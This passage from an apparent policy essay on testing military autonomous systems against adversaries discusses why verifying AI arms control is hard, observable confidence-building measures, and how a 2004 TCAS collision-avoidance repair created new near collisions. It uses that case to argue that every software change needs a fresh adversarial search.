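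Verification is also a problem for formal agreements. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) contrast AI with the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Under that treaty, inspectors measured neutrons to distinguish a banned missile from a permitted one that looked identical. They argue that no comparable measurement can show how a neural network will behave, and that the tools for interpreting such networks are not yet mature. They think it may be too early for AI arms control and point to confidence-building measures, which aim to reduce risk through transparency and cooperation instead of agreed limits. Puscas's *AI and International Security* lists information exchange, military constraints and verification among the forms of these measures to date. The report, written for the UN's disarmament research institute, maps the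 risks of AI without proposing specific measures.

The most practical agreements would probably concern behaviour that each side can see from outside, so that neither would need to inspect the other's software. The two sides could keep their automatic systems a minimum distance apart, announce exercises, or avoid pointing targeting radars at each other. Each would give up some surprise and freedom of movement, and an opponent could exploit the rules by operating just outside the agreed distance. Testers should include a Red that keeps the agreement, one that breaks it deliberately, and one that breaks it by accident.

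### A TCAS repair that caused new failures

Changes to Blue's rules can also backfire, as the TCAS evaluation shows. TCAS sometimes reverses its advice during an encounter, for example from "climb" to "descend". Some reversals are meant to protect a pilot who follows the advice from one who ignores it or does the opposite. After observations in Europe revealed weaknesses in this logic, engineers proposed a repair in 2004.

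The FAA's technical centre simulated about 8.4 million encounters, many of them timed to be as difficult as possible for TCAS. Lincoln Laboratory looked for encounters in which the old and revised versions had different outcomes:

| Type of encounter | Near collisions removed | New near collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Both aircraft have TCAS, one pilot ignores the advice | 648 | 40 |
| Only one aircraft has TCAS | 223 | 18 |
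| Both aircraft have TCAS, both pilots follow the advice | 0 | 23 |

The revision worked well in the situation it was meant for, but when both pilots behaved correctly, it removed no near collisions and added 23. In most of these, an aircraft was climbing or descending at 5,000 feet per minute when TCAS issued advice to go the other way. The aircraft needed time to level off, and the tracking software lagged behind its actual motion. The new logic therefore classified both aircraft as moving in the same vertical direction, as if one pilot were ignoring the advice, and reversed the advice unnecessarily.

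An earlier version of the repair performed worse. It included code for another problem, seen only in simulations, in which pilots followed a reversal and ended up closer together than they would have been without it. Lincoln Laboratory found that this code unexpectedly reduced performance when both pilots followed their advice. The designers withdrew the code so that it wouldn't delay the rest of the repair.

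The same revision replaced the instruction "Adjust vertical speed" with "Level off". This solved 60 encounters and caused trouble in 17. In 13 of those 17, the change had shifted a later instruction by one second, and the aircraft already had little margin.

The counts do not measure the change in risk for real flights, because the encounters were deliberately difficult. Chludzinski concluded that the 23 new near collisions were undesirable but no cause for alarm, because they required both extreme vertical speeds and an uncommon combination of equipment. An official judging a weapons system should be more careful with that argument, because an opponent, unlike other air traffic, can create rare conditions on purpose once it discovers them.

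### Why each change needs a new search

After a repair, the testers have to search for failures the repair created as well as replay the old ones. The attacks on KataGo showed that replaying old failures is not enough. Differential AST can concentrate the new search on sequences in which only the new version of Blue fails. The testers also need the full search to find failures that both versions share.

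Even a small change to the rules can need testing. A one-second difference turned some TCAS encounters into near collisions, and Blue's software may have similar thresholds. Asmar and Kochenderfer explain that decades of development left TCAS with many hand-written rules, so complex that the logic is hard to revise. For its successor, a computer derives the rules from a list of costs. That may make revision easier, but changing one cost could alter the advice in many situations, so a revision to that system also requires a new search.

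The directive partly supports this. The Department of Defense requires further testing when a weapon is changed after its first operational tests, and says developers should use simulation whenever feasible. It also calls for a new senior review when a modified weapon's algorithms, or the countermeasures its owner expects from an adversary, differ substantially from what senior officials approved.

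*Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, from ExecutiveGov, reports on a more recent order, a memo about counter-drone systems that the US secretary of war signed on 28 September 2026. Under the memo, the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, and commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. The limit on repeat reviews is sensible for cosmetic or administrative changes, but when software reacts to an opponent, it may take a new search for unstable interactions to find out whether a change creates new risk.

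The delay need not be long, because the 23-day search described earlier would take less than six hours on 100 machines. Checking the results by hand will probably take longer than the search. The testers should also repeat the search when intelligence suggests that Red has changed, even if Blue's software has not.
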